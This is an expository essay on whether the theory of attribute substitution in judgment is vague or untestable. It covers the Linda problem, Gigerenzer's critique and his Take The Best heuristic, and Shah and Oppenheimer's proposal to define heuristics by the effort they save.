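# Attribute substitution: objections that it is vague or untestable, and the replies

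## What attribute substitution claims and what a test of it would need

In the psychology of judgment, attribute substitution is the theory that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one instead, without noticing the switch. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed it in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002) as a common explanation for errors that Kahneman and Amos Tversky had studied since the early 1970s. Critics object that explanations of this kind rename an error after it has been observed, and that a researcher could fit them to almost any result.

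The best-known of these errors comes from the Linda problem. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, and as a student she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia whether "Linda is a bank teller" or "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" was more probable. Of these students, 85% chose the second statement.

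It cannot be the more probable one. Write T for "Linda is a bank teller" and F for "Linda is active in the feminist movement". If Linda is a bank teller, she either is or is not an active feminist, so

P(T) = P(T and F) + P(T and not F).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(T and F) cannot exceed P(T). Suppose 1,000 women fit the description, ten of them are bank tellers, and nine of those ten are active feminists. The chance that Linda is a bank teller is 1%, and the chance that she is a feminist bank teller is 0.9%. Requiring that she also be a feminist cannot add women to the count, however well feminism suits her. Psychologists call this law the conjunction rule and the popular answer the conjunction fallacy.

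Perhaps the students took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, in which case their answer breaks no rule. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by asking 119 new students to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, so that nothing would prompt them to contrast the two. Of these students, 82% still rated the conjunction, that Linda is a feminist bank teller, higher. When the plain statement was reworded to say that Linda is a bank teller whether or not she is a feminist, 57% of 75 students still rated the conjunction higher. When 60 students were asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the conjunction.

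Training in statistics helped in one format but not in another. Among 32 doctoral students in decision science who ranked eight statements about Linda, 85% put the conjunction above the plain bank teller. Among 64 social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated the two statements directly, only 36% made the error. An explanation of the Linda problem should therefore account for both why the wrong answer appeals to people and why some people in some formats resist it.

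### The account, step by step

Kahneman and Frederick's explanation uses two attributes. The target attribute is what a person is asked to judge, here the probability that Linda is a bank teller. The heuristic attribute is what the person assesses instead. Kahneman repeated their definition in *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice* (2003), saying that people judge by a heuristic when they assess the target attribute by substituting "a related heuristic attribute that comes more readily to mind".

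Attribute substitution starts with a target attribute that is hard to assess. For example, nobody has figures on the careers of outspoken philosophy graduates. When people can simply recall the answer, as with their own birthday, the theory predicts no substitution.

Next, a related attribute has to be highly accessible, meaning that an assessment of it comes to mind with little effort. Some assessments, such as how similar two things are or whether something is good or bad, are always accessible, and people make them without intending to. Recent events can make others accessible. Kahneman's example is a survey by Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz, who asked students how happy they were with life and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers were almost uncorrelated when the happiness question came first. When the dating question came first, the correlation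 rose to 0.66, presumably because students still had their love lives in mind when they rated their happiness. In the Linda problem, the accessible attribute is representativeness, or how well Linda matches the typical member of a group.

The person then carries the easy answer over to the scale of the hard question. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller, so the person gives the feminist bank teller the higher probability. This is sensible as a judgment of resemblance but wrong as a judgment of probability, because adding a detail that suits Linda improves the match but can't raise the probability. Kahneman compares this to a visual illusion in a photograph of two horses. The horses are the same size on the page, but the photograph shows depth, and viewers who try to report the horses' size on the page instead report their apparent size in the scene.

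The last part of the claim is that people fail to catch the mistake. Kahneman calls fast, effortless thinking System 1 and slow, effortful thinking System 2, and he holds that System 2 checks the output of System 1 only lightly. Frederick tested this checking with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents. Half of 93 Princeton students and 56% of 293 University of Michigan students got it wrong. Kahneman adds that people who substitute one attribute for another understand the question but don't notice the switch, and that if they do notice it, they adjust the answer or drop it.

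### From three heuristics to an open list

In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman explained about a dozen biases by three heuristics: representativeness, availability and anchoring. Availability fits the newer definition of attribute substitution as easily as representativeness does. The target attribute is how common something is, and the heuristic attribute is how easily examples come to mind. Kahneman accepts that anchoring does not fit. People give a higher estimate after considering a high number, but that number is a value of the target attribute itself, so no second attribute replaces the target.

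The theory covers much that the 1974 article did not. Paul Slovic and his colleagues had argued that people judge the costs and benefits of a technology by how much they like it, and Kahneman counts this "affect heuristic" as a case of substitution. He, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein had similarly interpreted jurors' punitive awards as outrage expressed in dollars. Kahneman says there is no finite list of heuristic attributes.

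Kahneman concedes that the 1974 article never defined a heuristic, and that it described heuristics variously as principles, processes and sources of cues. In his view the vagueness "did no damage", since there were only three heuristics and each had an adequate definition of its own. Keren and Teigen (2004), in *Yet Another Look at the Heuristics and Biases Approach*, also noticed how rarely anyone in the field attempted a definition. They suggested that the imprecision may have been deliberate, with the word serving as a hint that some psychological process was at work. Even if Kahneman's defence works for the old theory, it does not work for attribute substitution, because the list of heuristics is now open and the general definition has to settle what counts as one.

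There is some evidence that this boundary has moved. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman discussed an illusion of picture size much like the one with the horses, as an example of influences that the word "heuristic" fit less well. They reasoned that viewers are unlikely to use an object's real size to estimate its size in the picture, and that the real size just pulls the estimate towards it, as an anchor does. Twenty years later Kahneman presented the same kind of illusion as a model case of attribute substitution. The later classification may well be better, but it is hard to say what observation prompted the change or what observation would reverse it.

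### Three complaints and how to answer them

Critics often call explanations of this kind vague, post hoc and unfalsifiable all at once, but a theory can have one of these faults without the others.

Critics call the theory vague because it does not say which attribute people will substitute, or when. Someone who reads Linda's description may notice how well she fits a stereotype, like her, or find a feminist bank teller easy to picture, and any of these reactions could stand in for a judgment of probability. Kahneman acknowledges that his account "does not make specific predictions about the heuristics that will be used" in a given case, but it offers a way to arrive at such predictions by asking which attribute is most accessible. That helps only if researchers can measure accessibility without relying on the probability judgments they want to explain. They might time how quickly people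 assess each attribute, or see which assessments hold up while people try to remember a string of digits.

The theory also needs to specify when System 2 intervenes, and the record on this is not encouraging. Tversky and Kahneman had expected even untrained students to spot the repeated item in the list of eight statements and apply the conjunction rule, but neither the untrained students nor most of the doctoral students did. A theory that met this requirement would have predicted that result, as well as the much lower error rate among trained students who rated the two statements directly.

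An explanation is post hoc if a researcher constructs it after seeing the error. Anyone who knows that people favour the feminist bank teller can find some attribute on which she scores higher. To avoid explaining the error post hoc, researchers have to name the heuristic attribute, and say how they will measure it, before they see the probability judgments. Tversky and Kahneman largely did this for the Linda problem. They wrote the description to fit a feminist and not a bank teller, and they predicted how people would order the statements by resemblance. A separate group of 88 students, asked only about resemblance, mostly produced that order, and their average ranking matched the probability ranking almost exactly.

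Kahneman and Frederick applied their theory to the dating survey 14 years after the survey was published, so it is weak evidence for the theory. But the survey's design is good, because the experimenter decides which attribute will be accessible. Researchers can fix the post hoc problem by repeating the study with a new pair of questions and a prediction written beforehand.

A theory can still be vague even when its predictions are made in advance. In 1980 Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to suppose that the tennis champion Björn Borg reached the next Wimbledon final. They predicted in advance that people would think him more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set, because the longer description suggests a stronger player. 72% did, again violating the conjunction rule. But the heuristic attribute was now how strong a player the outcome implied, whereas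 for Linda it had been resemblance to a stereotype, and the term "representativeness" covered both.

The most serious charge is that the theory is unfalsifiable, meaning that no result could count against it. This is false of the specific claim that resemblance explains the Linda error. If students asked about resemblance had ranked the plain bank teller above the feminist one, while students asked about probability still favoured the feminist, resemblance could not have explained the error. The general theory would survive, though, because a defender could propose another heuristic attribute, such as how easy the feminist bank teller is to imagine. If most students had answered correctly, a defender could say that System 2 had corrected them. To make the general theory testable, its defenders would have to commit beforehand to a short list of candidate attributes and to the conditions under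 which correction should occur. For example, they might predict more errors among people who are remembering digits, and accept that the theory had failed the test if errors did not increase.

Hazard (2019), in *Prereq*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, asked how one could distinguish a brain that swaps the question for an easier one from a brain that answers the original question with a rule of thumb. Both could give the same answer, so a successful prediction would not settle which had happened. Hazard concluded that Kahneman probably means only that people respond as if they had been asked something else, not that they literally swap questions. On that reading, a close match between resemblance judgments and probability judgments is most of what the theory needs. But Kahneman also says that people fail to notice they are answering a different question. Matching answers alone cannot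 establish this, because it is a claim about what happens in people's heads.

In the best-known critique of heuristics as explanations, *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) objected that representativeness, availability and anchoring were undefined labels, that one or another would fit almost any result after the fact, and that nobody had turned them into falsifiable process models, meaning step-by-step accounts precise enough to predict a judgment before it is made. Kahneman and Frederick did not name attribute substitution until 2002, so whether his objections apply to it has to be argued. Navarro (2015), in *Vague Heuristics*, separated the 1996 charge of vagueness into six parts and presented the 2002 chapter as a response to objections of this sort. The response works on some points, since a general definition now exists and anchoring falls outside it. The complaint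 that nobody can say what triggers a particular heuristic has held up better, since Kahneman conceded much of it in 2003.

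## Gigerenzer's objection that heuristics are labels, and his alternative

Gigerenzer's 1996 critique appeared in the same issue of *Psychological Review* as Kahneman and Tversky's defense of their work against him. In half of the critique, he argues that the conjunction rule and similar laws are too narrow a standard for calling people's answers errors. In the other half, he argues that words such as "representativeness" do not explain the answers, whether or not they are errors.

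### Too little and too much

Gigerenzer argued that the heuristics explain too little without process models and an account of when people use each one. A process model of the Linda problem would have to specify which of Linda's features people compare with the stereotype, how they combine those features, and how they turn the resulting impression into a probability. He granted that loose ideas were understandable in the early 1970s, but he thought 25 years of experiments should have made them more precise.

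Gigerenzer thought that the heuristics also explain too much, because they can fit opposite results. His example concerns base rates, meaning how common something is in the population that a case comes from. In an early experiment, Kahneman and Tversky gave people short personality descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from those of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. Other participants were told there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. If a description fits both professions equally well, the answer should be 30% in the first case and 70% in the second, but swapping the numbers changed people's answers only slightly. The usual explanation is that people relied on representativeness. They judged how much the person resembled an engineer, which does not depend on how many engineers there are.

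In other experiments people make the opposite error and stick too closely to the base rate despite new evidence. Gigerenzer pointed out that anchoring explains this just as easily, since people may start from the base rate and adjust too little. Each explanation could be true of its own experiment, but researchers can't use either heuristic to predict which error people will make in the next one.

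Gigerenzer also accused Kahneman and Tversky of redescription, which means restating a finding in other words and offering the restatement as its explanation. He compared this to Molière's joke that opium makes people sleepy because of its "dormative" properties. He was criticizing their account of a survey question about 100 men, which asked how many had had a heart attack and how many were over 55 and had had a heart attack. When people answered in percentages, 65% violated the conjunction rule, but when they answered in numbers of men, only 25% did. Kahneman and Tversky explained that counting gives people a salient cue to the right answer. Gigerenzer asked what makes one cue more salient than another. The explanation is circular if the only evidence of salience is that people got the answer right.

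He wanted explanations more like his own account of why counts help people interpret medical tests, which he repeated in a later article. Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, described a disease that affects 10% of people and a test that detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm to 10% of healthy people. To find the chance that someone who tests positive is ill, a person working with probabilities has to calculate

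(0.1 × 0.9) / [(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.1)] = 0.5.

A person working with counts learns that in every 100 people, nine of the ten who are sick test positive, as do nine of the 90 who are healthy. To find the probability that someone who tests positive is sick, they need only calculate 9 / (9 + 9). Anyone can count the steps in this calculation before running an experiment. Among 160 gynaecologists, 21% could solve a problem of this type from probabilities, and 87% could after learning to convert the probabilities into counts.

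Gigerenzer ended his critique by saying that a theory can fail by being wrong or by being indeterminate. He thought the second might be worse for science because researchers cannot "prove, disprove, or even improve" an indeterminate theory. Some people who disagreed with him about norms accepted his criticism of method. The philosopher Vranas (2000), in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, defended the conjunction rule against him but considered his remarks on method "on the right track".

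### Kahneman and Tversky's reply

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that much good psychology would fail Gigerenzer's test. Their example was Gestalt psychology, whose principles describe how people see separate elements as a group. People tend to group elements that look similar and to see a line as continuing smoothly. These principles do not predict how people will group the elements of every display, but they are valuable, and they lasted much longer than the first attempts to turn them into models. So psychologists who insist on process models too early may spend their effort on models that do not last.

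They had also tested predictions. For example, they asked people to estimate how many seven-letter words in four pages of text end in "ing", and how many have "n" as their sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so the "ing" words cannot be more common. But "ing" words come to mind more easily, and as availability predicts, the median estimate for them was nearly three times higher.

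If counting helps because it lets people see that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, it should stop helping when each person estimates only one group. In their most telling experiment, they tested this by asking 100 Stanford students to suppose that 1,000 women fit Linda's description. Of the 36 students who estimated both the number of bank tellers and the number of feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. Another 33 students estimated only the bank tellers, with a median answer of 13 to 20. The remaining 31 estimated only the feminist bank tellers, with a median answer of more than 50.

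This is a good answer to the charge of redescription, at least in this case. The talk of salient cues led to a correct prediction about where counting would help and where it would not. Gigerenzer objected that no student had contradicted himself, since different students gave the two estimates. Kahneman and Tversky answered that a drug trial can show that one drug works better than another even though no patient takes both. They added that the difference between the estimates needs an explanation whether or not anyone calls it an error, and that Gigerenzer had not offered one.

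The reply is much weaker on base rates. Kahneman and Tversky listed several conditions in which people make more use of them, such as when the numbers come after the personality description or when the experimenter encourages people to think like statisticians. But researchers found these conditions one at a time, and the conditions do not follow from the idea of representativeness. Kahneman and Tversky in effect concede this by comparing heuristics to Gestalt principles, which don't predict what people will see when two of the principles conflict. Attribute substitution might explain the conditions better, since each one plausibly makes the base rate more accessible, but someone would have to measure that accessibility separately.

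This dispute reflects a disagreement about what theories are for. Starmer and Sugden (2025), in *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics*, quote an interview in which Kahneman said that science "is about making discoveries, it is not about having a theory". Representativeness does well by that standard, because it led researchers to unexpected effects. But a concept can be good at suggesting experiments and still explain little about their results. Kahneman and Frederick offered attribute substitution as an explanation, so it is fair to hold it to Gigerenzer's standard.

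### Whether regression is also attribute substitution

In a 2011 review article, *Heuristic Decision Making*, Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier argued that most methods of inference involve attribute substitution, including multiple regression, a statistical method that estimates an unknown quantity by adding up weighted cues. An economist might use regression to estimate a city's population from whether it has a university and a major football team. She would be using attributes she knows to judge one she doesn't, yet regression is the sort of laborious calculation that heuristics are supposed to avoid. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier considered it more specific to define heuristics by the effort they save, as Anuj Shah and Daniel Oppenheimer had proposed.

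A defender can reply that the economist answers the question she was asked, using the football team as evidence about the population. This reply fits Kahneman's definition of substitution, in which the easier attribute replaces the target attribute.

The distinction makes a difference that researchers can measure. Suppose that a student's application essay is two standard deviations better than average, and that the correlation between essays and later grades is 0.3. Write *z* for the number of standard deviations above average. With a single cue, regression gives

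predicted *z* for grades = 0.3 × *z* for the essay = 0.6,

because the essay is weak evidence. Someone who judges the essay and reports the result as a forecast of grades would predict 2. Kahneman and Tversky had found that people's numerical predictions do tend to be too extreme in this way. They also found that telling people that a personality description had little predictive value did not bring their judgments closer to the base rates. A person who was using the description as evidence should have given it less weight.

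The regression objection doesn't refute the definition, but it does show that some experiments can't detect substitution. People who only have to say which of two students will get better grades will give the same answer whether or not they multiply every score by 0.3, because multiplying leaves the order unchanged. It is also unclear how complete the substitution is supposed to be. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011), in *The recognition heuristic*, noted that descriptions of availability seem to imply that people ignore all other information, but that nobody had stated this explicitly. If substitution can be partial, a forecast of 1.2 could come from partial substitution or from slightly overrating essays as evidence.

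### Take The Best

Gigerenzer's alternative is to study fast-and-frugal heuristics, which are rules that state which information a person looks up, when the search stops and how the person decides. The best known is Take The Best. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, set it out for questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants:

1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose it. If you have heard of neither, guess.
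2. If you have heard of both, look up what you know about them one cue at a time, starting with the most valid cue.
3. Stop at the first cue that one city has and the other does not.
4. Choose the city that has it. If no cue separates the cities, guess.

The validity of a cue is how often it points to the larger city when the two cities differ on it. For example, when only one of two cities has a team in the top football league, that city is larger 87% of the time. Gigerenzer and Goldstein used nine cues, and their data for four cities were as follows.

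| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne | Dortmund | Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Top-league football team | 0.87 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| On the intercity rail line | 0.78 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | yes | no | no | yes |
| One-letter licence plate | 0.75 | no | yes | no | yes |
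| University | 0.71 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | no | no | yes | no |
| In former East Germany | 0.51 | no | no | no | no |

Someone comparing Hamburg with Cologne finds no difference on the first four cues. The fifth separates them because Hamburg is a state capital and Cologne is not, so the person stops and correctly chooses Hamburg. The licence plate cue would have favoured Cologne, but the person never reaches it.

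A weighted additive rule uses every cue, adding up the weights for each city and choosing the city with the higher total. With the validities as weights, Hamburg scores 4.04 and Cologne 4.02, so this rule and Take The Best both choose Hamburg, and a researcher cannot tell from the answer which one a person used. The rules disagree about Dortmund and Düsseldorf. Take The Best stops at the football team and chooses Dortmund, while the weighted additive rule chooses Düsseldorf, by 3.92 to 3.83. With enough pairs like this, a researcher can find out which rule better predicts a person's choices, a test that nobody could have derived from the word "representativeness" alone.

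Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared Take The Best with five rules that use all the cues, including multiple regression, on every pair of the 83 largest German cities. They simulated people with different amounts of knowledge, and Take The Best was at least as accurate as the other rules while looking up less information. However, in this comparison they assumed that people reason with Take The Best and did not test it.

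The recognition step also leads to a surprising prediction. Suppose that someone knows nothing about German cities except that she has heard of half of them, and that a city she has heard of is larger than one she has not 80% of the time. In about half of all pairs she recognises exactly one city. She gets 80% of those right and guesses on the rest, so her score is

(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 65%.

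A person who had heard of every city but knew nothing else about them would have to guess each time and would score 50%. Gigerenzer's group arrived at this idea after German students unexpectedly did slightly better on American cities than on German ones, which spoiled an experiment. But the idea was precise enough to test again. In 2009 the BBC asked listeners whether Detroit or Milwaukee was larger, and 82% in London correctly chose Detroit, compared with 65% in New York.

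Simple rules can also do well in business. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier cited a 2008 study by Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim of how companies predict which past customers will buy again. Managers often rely on a single cue and assume that a customer who has bought nothing for a set period, such as nine months, will not return. Wübben and von Wangenheim compared this rule with a statistical model of purchasing. The rule correctly classified 83% of a clothing retailer's customers, against 75% for the model, and 77% of an airline's customers, against 74%. At an online music retailer, both correctly classified 77%.

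This is evidence that a simple rule can be accurate, but it doesn't explain why people make errors. Neither the managers' rule nor Take The Best applies to the Linda problem. Gigerenzer and Goldstein designed Take The Best for facts that people retrieve from memory, and they mentioned the Linda problem as a task in which the experimenter supplies the information instead. Gigerenzer might answer that there are fewer errors to explain than psychologists think. In 2018 he argued that researchers have a "bias bias", seeing systematic errors where there is only random error or no error. But the Stanford students' estimates differed systematically between groups, and Take The Best does not account for that.

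### Doubts about testing the alternative

Take The Best requires people to have ranked their cues by validity, and it is not obvious how they could. To work out the validity of the football cue, a person would have to take pairs of cities in which only one has a team and check which is larger, which requires knowing the populations they are trying to guess. People might get a rough order from the few cities they know well. Researchers would then need to find out each person's order before looking at the choices, because one of the 362,880 possible orders of nine cues will often fit those choices.

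The recognition step has drawn more criticism. In the original experiments, people chose the city they recognised about 93% of the time. Oppenheimer (2003), in *Not so fast! (and not so frugal!)*, pointed out that these were the 30 largest cities in Germany, so people may have chosen Berlin because they knew it was big. He paired invented cities such as Heingjing with real ones near Stanford that people knew to be small, and participants judged the real city larger in only 37% of trials. When he used places famous for reasons other than size, such as Chernobyl, Nantucket and Timbuktu, participants judged the famous place larger in just over 40% of trials. If they had relied on recognition alone, both figures should have been close to 100%.

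Gigerenzer and Goldstein replied in 2011 that this was not a fair test. People who already know that a city is small have no need to infer its size from recognition. Half of the cities were also invented, and invented cities don't belong to any real set in which recognition could be a good or bad guide to population. They also argued that people first judge whether recognition is worth relying on, and some evidence supports this. In a study of Swiss cities, 89% of judgments about population agreed with the recognition rule, compared with only 54% of judgments about distance from the centre of Switzerland, for which recognition is nearly useless. Across 43 experiments and experimental conditions, the correlation between the validity of recognition and people's agreement with the rule was 0.57.

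Oppenheimer had anticipated a reply of this type. His participants did the same task as those in the original experiments, with only the cities changed. If people have to examine what they know about each city before deciding whether to trust recognition, they are using more than one cue, and the process is neither as fast nor as frugal as claimed. The reply also lets defenders of fast-and-frugal heuristics explain away choices that do not fit one rule by saying that people switched to another, much as defenders of attribute substitution can propose another heuristic attribute.

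A failed test is harder to explain away here, because Gigerenzer and Goldstein stated in advance some of the conditions in which the recognition rule should work, and a test that met those conditions could count against it. They also cited a model by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto that predicts how people learn from feedback which rule to use. But when they reviewed a decade of research in 2011, they conceded that the way people judge whether to rely on recognition was "not yet well understood", a gap similar to the one Gigerenzer criticized in Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics.

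## Shah and Oppenheimer's proposal to define heuristics by the effort they save

Gigerenzer responded to loosely defined heuristics by specifying a few precise ones. Shah and Oppenheimer, in *Heuristics Made Easy* (2008), tried to define heuristics in general. They complained that the word had "lost its meaning" because researchers used it to describe nearly everything. Marketing researchers, for example, had proposed a brand name heuristic, a country of origin heuristic, a price heuristic and a scarcity heuristic. Each is little more than the claim that people think better of a product when it has some favourable cue, so there could be as many heuristics as there are cues. Rival camps had also given different names to similar ideas, such as availability and recognition.

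Shah and Oppenheimer returned to Herbert Simon's view that heuristics produce satisfactory answers with modest amounts of computation. On their definition, a process is a heuristic only if it takes less effort than an optimal rule, and anyone who proposes a heuristic should explain how it saves effort. This excludes some guidelines. For example, a novice playing a chess master might try to remove as many pieces as possible, to avoid making mistakes that the master would recognise. This is not a heuristic, because taking pieces from a chess master takes a lot of effort.

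### Five demands and five ways to save effort

Shah and Oppenheimer measure effort against the weighted additive rule. Someone choosing a flat by this rule would list every relevant cue, such as rent, size and distance from work. She would find each flat's score on each cue, decide how much each cue matters, and calculate

value of a flat = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where each *x* is the flat's score on a cue and each *w* is the weight of that cue. She would then choose the flat with the highest value. The rule makes five demands, and each has a matching way to save effort.

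| Demand | Way to save effort | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify every cue | Examine fewer cues | Choose the flat with the lowest rent |
| Retrieve and store the value of each cue | Use values that are easier to retrieve or store | Remember that one car uses less fuel than another, but not how much less |
| Decide the weight of each cue | Simplify the weights | Give every cue equal weight |
| Add up the weighted values for each option | Integrate less information | Take the first flat that is good enough on every cue |
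| Compare all the options | Examine fewer options | Consider only the first two phone companies that come to mind |

People can combine these methods and use them without being aware of it. Attribute substitution combines the first two. Someone who judges Linda's career by resemblance uses a cue that comes to mind easily and ignores others, such as how many women are bank tellers.

Kahneman and Frederick said explicitly that people use cues that are easier to access, but only implied that people also examine fewer cues. They held that when people use base rates, System 2 is correcting an intuitive answer. Shah and Oppenheimer point out that this assumes intuition can't combine a base rate with a resemblance. This assumption is testable but easy to miss in the original theory.

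### Two doubtful cases of substitution

Shah and Oppenheimer argue that researchers had claimed attribute substitution without adequate evidence. One of their examples comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who considered substitution pervasive in moral, political and legal judgment. He proposed that people follow a moral heuristic of punishing, and not rewarding, betrayals of trust.

Sunstein's evidence was an experiment on car safety by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff. In serious accidents, drivers of one car had a 2% chance of dying from the crash. Drivers of the other had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag would kill them. Over two-thirds of participants chose the first car, which was almost twice as dangerous. When the choice was between a 2% risk and a 1.01% risk, with no betrayal, people preferred the lower risk.

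Shah and Oppenheimer argue that if this is attribute substitution, people must be answering "Is this a betrayal of trust?" in place of "Is this behaviour immoral?" Nobody had checked whether they were, or whether the question about betrayal was easier. It also isn't clear that morality was the target attribute, since the participants were choosing a car. Sunstein acknowledged that their aversion to the airbag might be a matter of taste. Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal Aversion Is Reasonable*, accepted that people use moral heuristics but disagreed with him about betrayal. They argued that when a safety product kills someone, it does further harm, for example by making people distrust manufacturers. If participants were thinking of that harm, they had noticed a real drawback and had not switched questions.

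The other example is the "warm glow heuristic", Benoît Monin's idea that people use how much they like something to judge how familiar it is. Duke, Fiacconi and Köhler (2014) report in *Parallel effects of processing fluency and positive affect on familiarity-based recognition decisions* that Monin found people were more likely to judge attractive faces as familiar than faces of average attractiveness. Moderately attractive faces also seemed more familiar to people who had just judged a less attractive set. Oppenheimer had co-written a paper on the warm glow heuristic, so he was partly criticizing his own work. He and Shah objected that liking accounted for only a modest amount of the variation in familiarity ratings, when it should have accounted for much more if people had replaced the question of familiarity with the question of liking.

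Given these objections, researchers who claim attribute substitution should show that people reframe the question, that the substitute question is easier to answer, and that the heuristic attribute is the only cue people use.

### Whether the heuristic attribute must be the only cue

The first two checks follow from Kahneman and Frederick's definition, but the third is too strict if it applies to people's final answers. In their account, System 2 can correct an intuitive judgment, so an answer that starts as pure liking may end up reflecting other information. In *Cognitive Psychology of Moral Intuitions*, Kahneman and Sunstein (2005) likewise wrote that the reflective system "may or may not provide an override" when people feel indignant.

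A weak overall effect is also compatible with complete substitution in a few judgments. Weil, Palma and Gawronski, in *Contextual Positivity-Familiarity Effects Are Unaffected by Known Moderators of Misattribution* (2020), briefly showed people a happy or sad face before each of 72 Chinese characters or blurred, schematic faces. Participants judged 49% of these items familiar after a happy face and 46% after a sad one. The happy and sad faces could have produced this difference by slightly influencing every judgment, or by completely determining 3% of judgments and not affecting the rest.

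The third check would be fairer if it were applied to the intuitive answer, before System 2 corrects it. Researchers could make correction harder by asking people to remember digits while they judge. If Kahneman and Frederick are right that only System 2 uses base rates, base rates should influence these judgments less. If base rates had just as much influence even though the digits clearly kept System 2 busy, that would count against the theory.

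Researchers could also make correction easier by warning participants. In another experiment, Weil and colleagues told some participants that the pictures they saw before the characters could affect their judgments of familiarity. Across all participants, 45% of characters seemed familiar after a pleasant picture and 41% after an unpleasant one. The warning made no detectable difference, which is awkward for a substitution account because Kahneman says that people who notice a substitution adjust their answer or drop it. Weil and colleagues favoured the explanation that positive feelings and feelings of familiarity are intrinsically linked. However, participants may not have believed the warning or bothered to act on it. Their feelings also came from a separate picture, whereas in Monin's experiment the feelings came from the face being judged.

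Sunstein (2005) offered a different defence in *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics*, replying to earlier critics that people can understand moral heuristics "in diverse ways". He wanted to include rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes misfire, even if people know they are following them. This saves the idea of moral heuristics only by loosening its connection to attribute substitution, because someone who deliberately follows a rule against rewarding betrayal has not unknowingly swapped one question for another.

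Applied consistently, the third check would exclude some of Gigerenzer's fast-and-frugal heuristics as well as many claims of attribute substitution. Oppenheimer had already questioned whether people who seem to rely on recognition use only that cue. In 2008 he and Shah concluded that recognition is an easy cue to use, but that nobody had established that people use it alone.

### Counting the effort saved

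Shah and Oppenheimer also proposed a way to measure how much effort a heuristic saves. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson had divided decisions into elementary operations, such as reading a value or comparing two options. Researchers can count the operations a rule needs and see how quickly the count rises as they add options or cues.

Suppose someone is choosing among four flats using five cues. She already knows the cues' weights, and every operation takes equal effort. She could use the full weighted additive rule, or she could choose the flat that is best on the most important cue, assuming there is no tie.

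| Operation | Full rule | Top cue only |
|---|---|---|
| Reading values | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 |
| Multiplying by weights | 4 × 5 = 20 | 0 |
| Adding | 4 × 4 = 16 | 0 |
| Comparing flats | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 59 | 7 |

With *a* options and *c* cues, the full rule takes 3*ac* − 1 operations and the top-cue rule takes 2*a* − 1. A fifth flat adds 15 operations to the full rule and 2 to the top-cue rule. With four flats, a sixth cue adds 12 operations to the full rule and none to the top-cue rule.

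Shah and Oppenheimer suggest comparing a heuristic's two slopes to find out how it saves effort. Here the top-cue rule's operation count rises by 2 for each extra flat and by 0 for each extra cue, which correctly suggests that the rule saves effort by ignoring cues. But measured against the full rule, it saves 13 operations on each extra flat and only 12 on each extra cue, which wrongly suggests that it saves more by skipping flats, when in fact it examines every one. Researchers would have to decide in advance which comparison to use.

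They would also have to decide when to start counting. The Take The Best heuristic needs few operations when someone already knows the order of the cues by validity, but finding that order can take a lot of work. The 83 German cities in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's study form 3,403 pairs, so checking nine cues on every pair takes 30,627 comparisons.

The method is even harder to apply to the Linda problem, because Kahneman and Frederick do not specify the steps to be counted in judging how much Linda resembles a feminist bank teller. The number of steps may not matter much either. Recognising a friend's face presumably requires a great deal of processing but feels effortless, and Kahneman thinks judgments of similarity are effortless in the same sense.

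Shah and Oppenheimer offer another test that doesn't require counting. If heuristics save effort, people should use them more when they have less mental capacity available. They cite a study in which people under greater cognitive load were more likely to divide goods equally, whereas people under less load adjusted the division in their own favour. This supports the idea that equal division saves effort, but it doesn't show how. People dividing $100 may examine fewer options by never considering unequal splits, or they may consider unequal splits but give fairness so much weight that nothing else matters. Shah and Oppenheimer admit that they can't tell which explanation is right.

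### Problems with the framework

The framework depends on what counts as a single cue. Shah and Oppenheimer treat outrage as one cue, although it depends on other information, such as who was hurt and how badly. They do so because people routinely become outraged without having to work it out. They borrow this idea of a "natural assessment" from Tversky and Kahneman, so part of their definition relies on the theory they are trying to make more precise.

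The boundary is especially unclear for the peak-end heuristic, in which people judge a painful experience by averaging its worst moment and its last. Kahneman and his colleagues considered this average a single natural assessment, but Shah and Oppenheimer say it might be two cues. If someone remembers ten moments of pain, adding them all up takes ten readings and nine additions, or 19 operations. Finding the worst moment takes ten readings and nine comparisons, and averaging it with the last takes an addition and a division, for a total of 21. By this count, the heuristic takes more effort than adding up the whole experience. It saves effort only if the worst moment comes to mind without a search.

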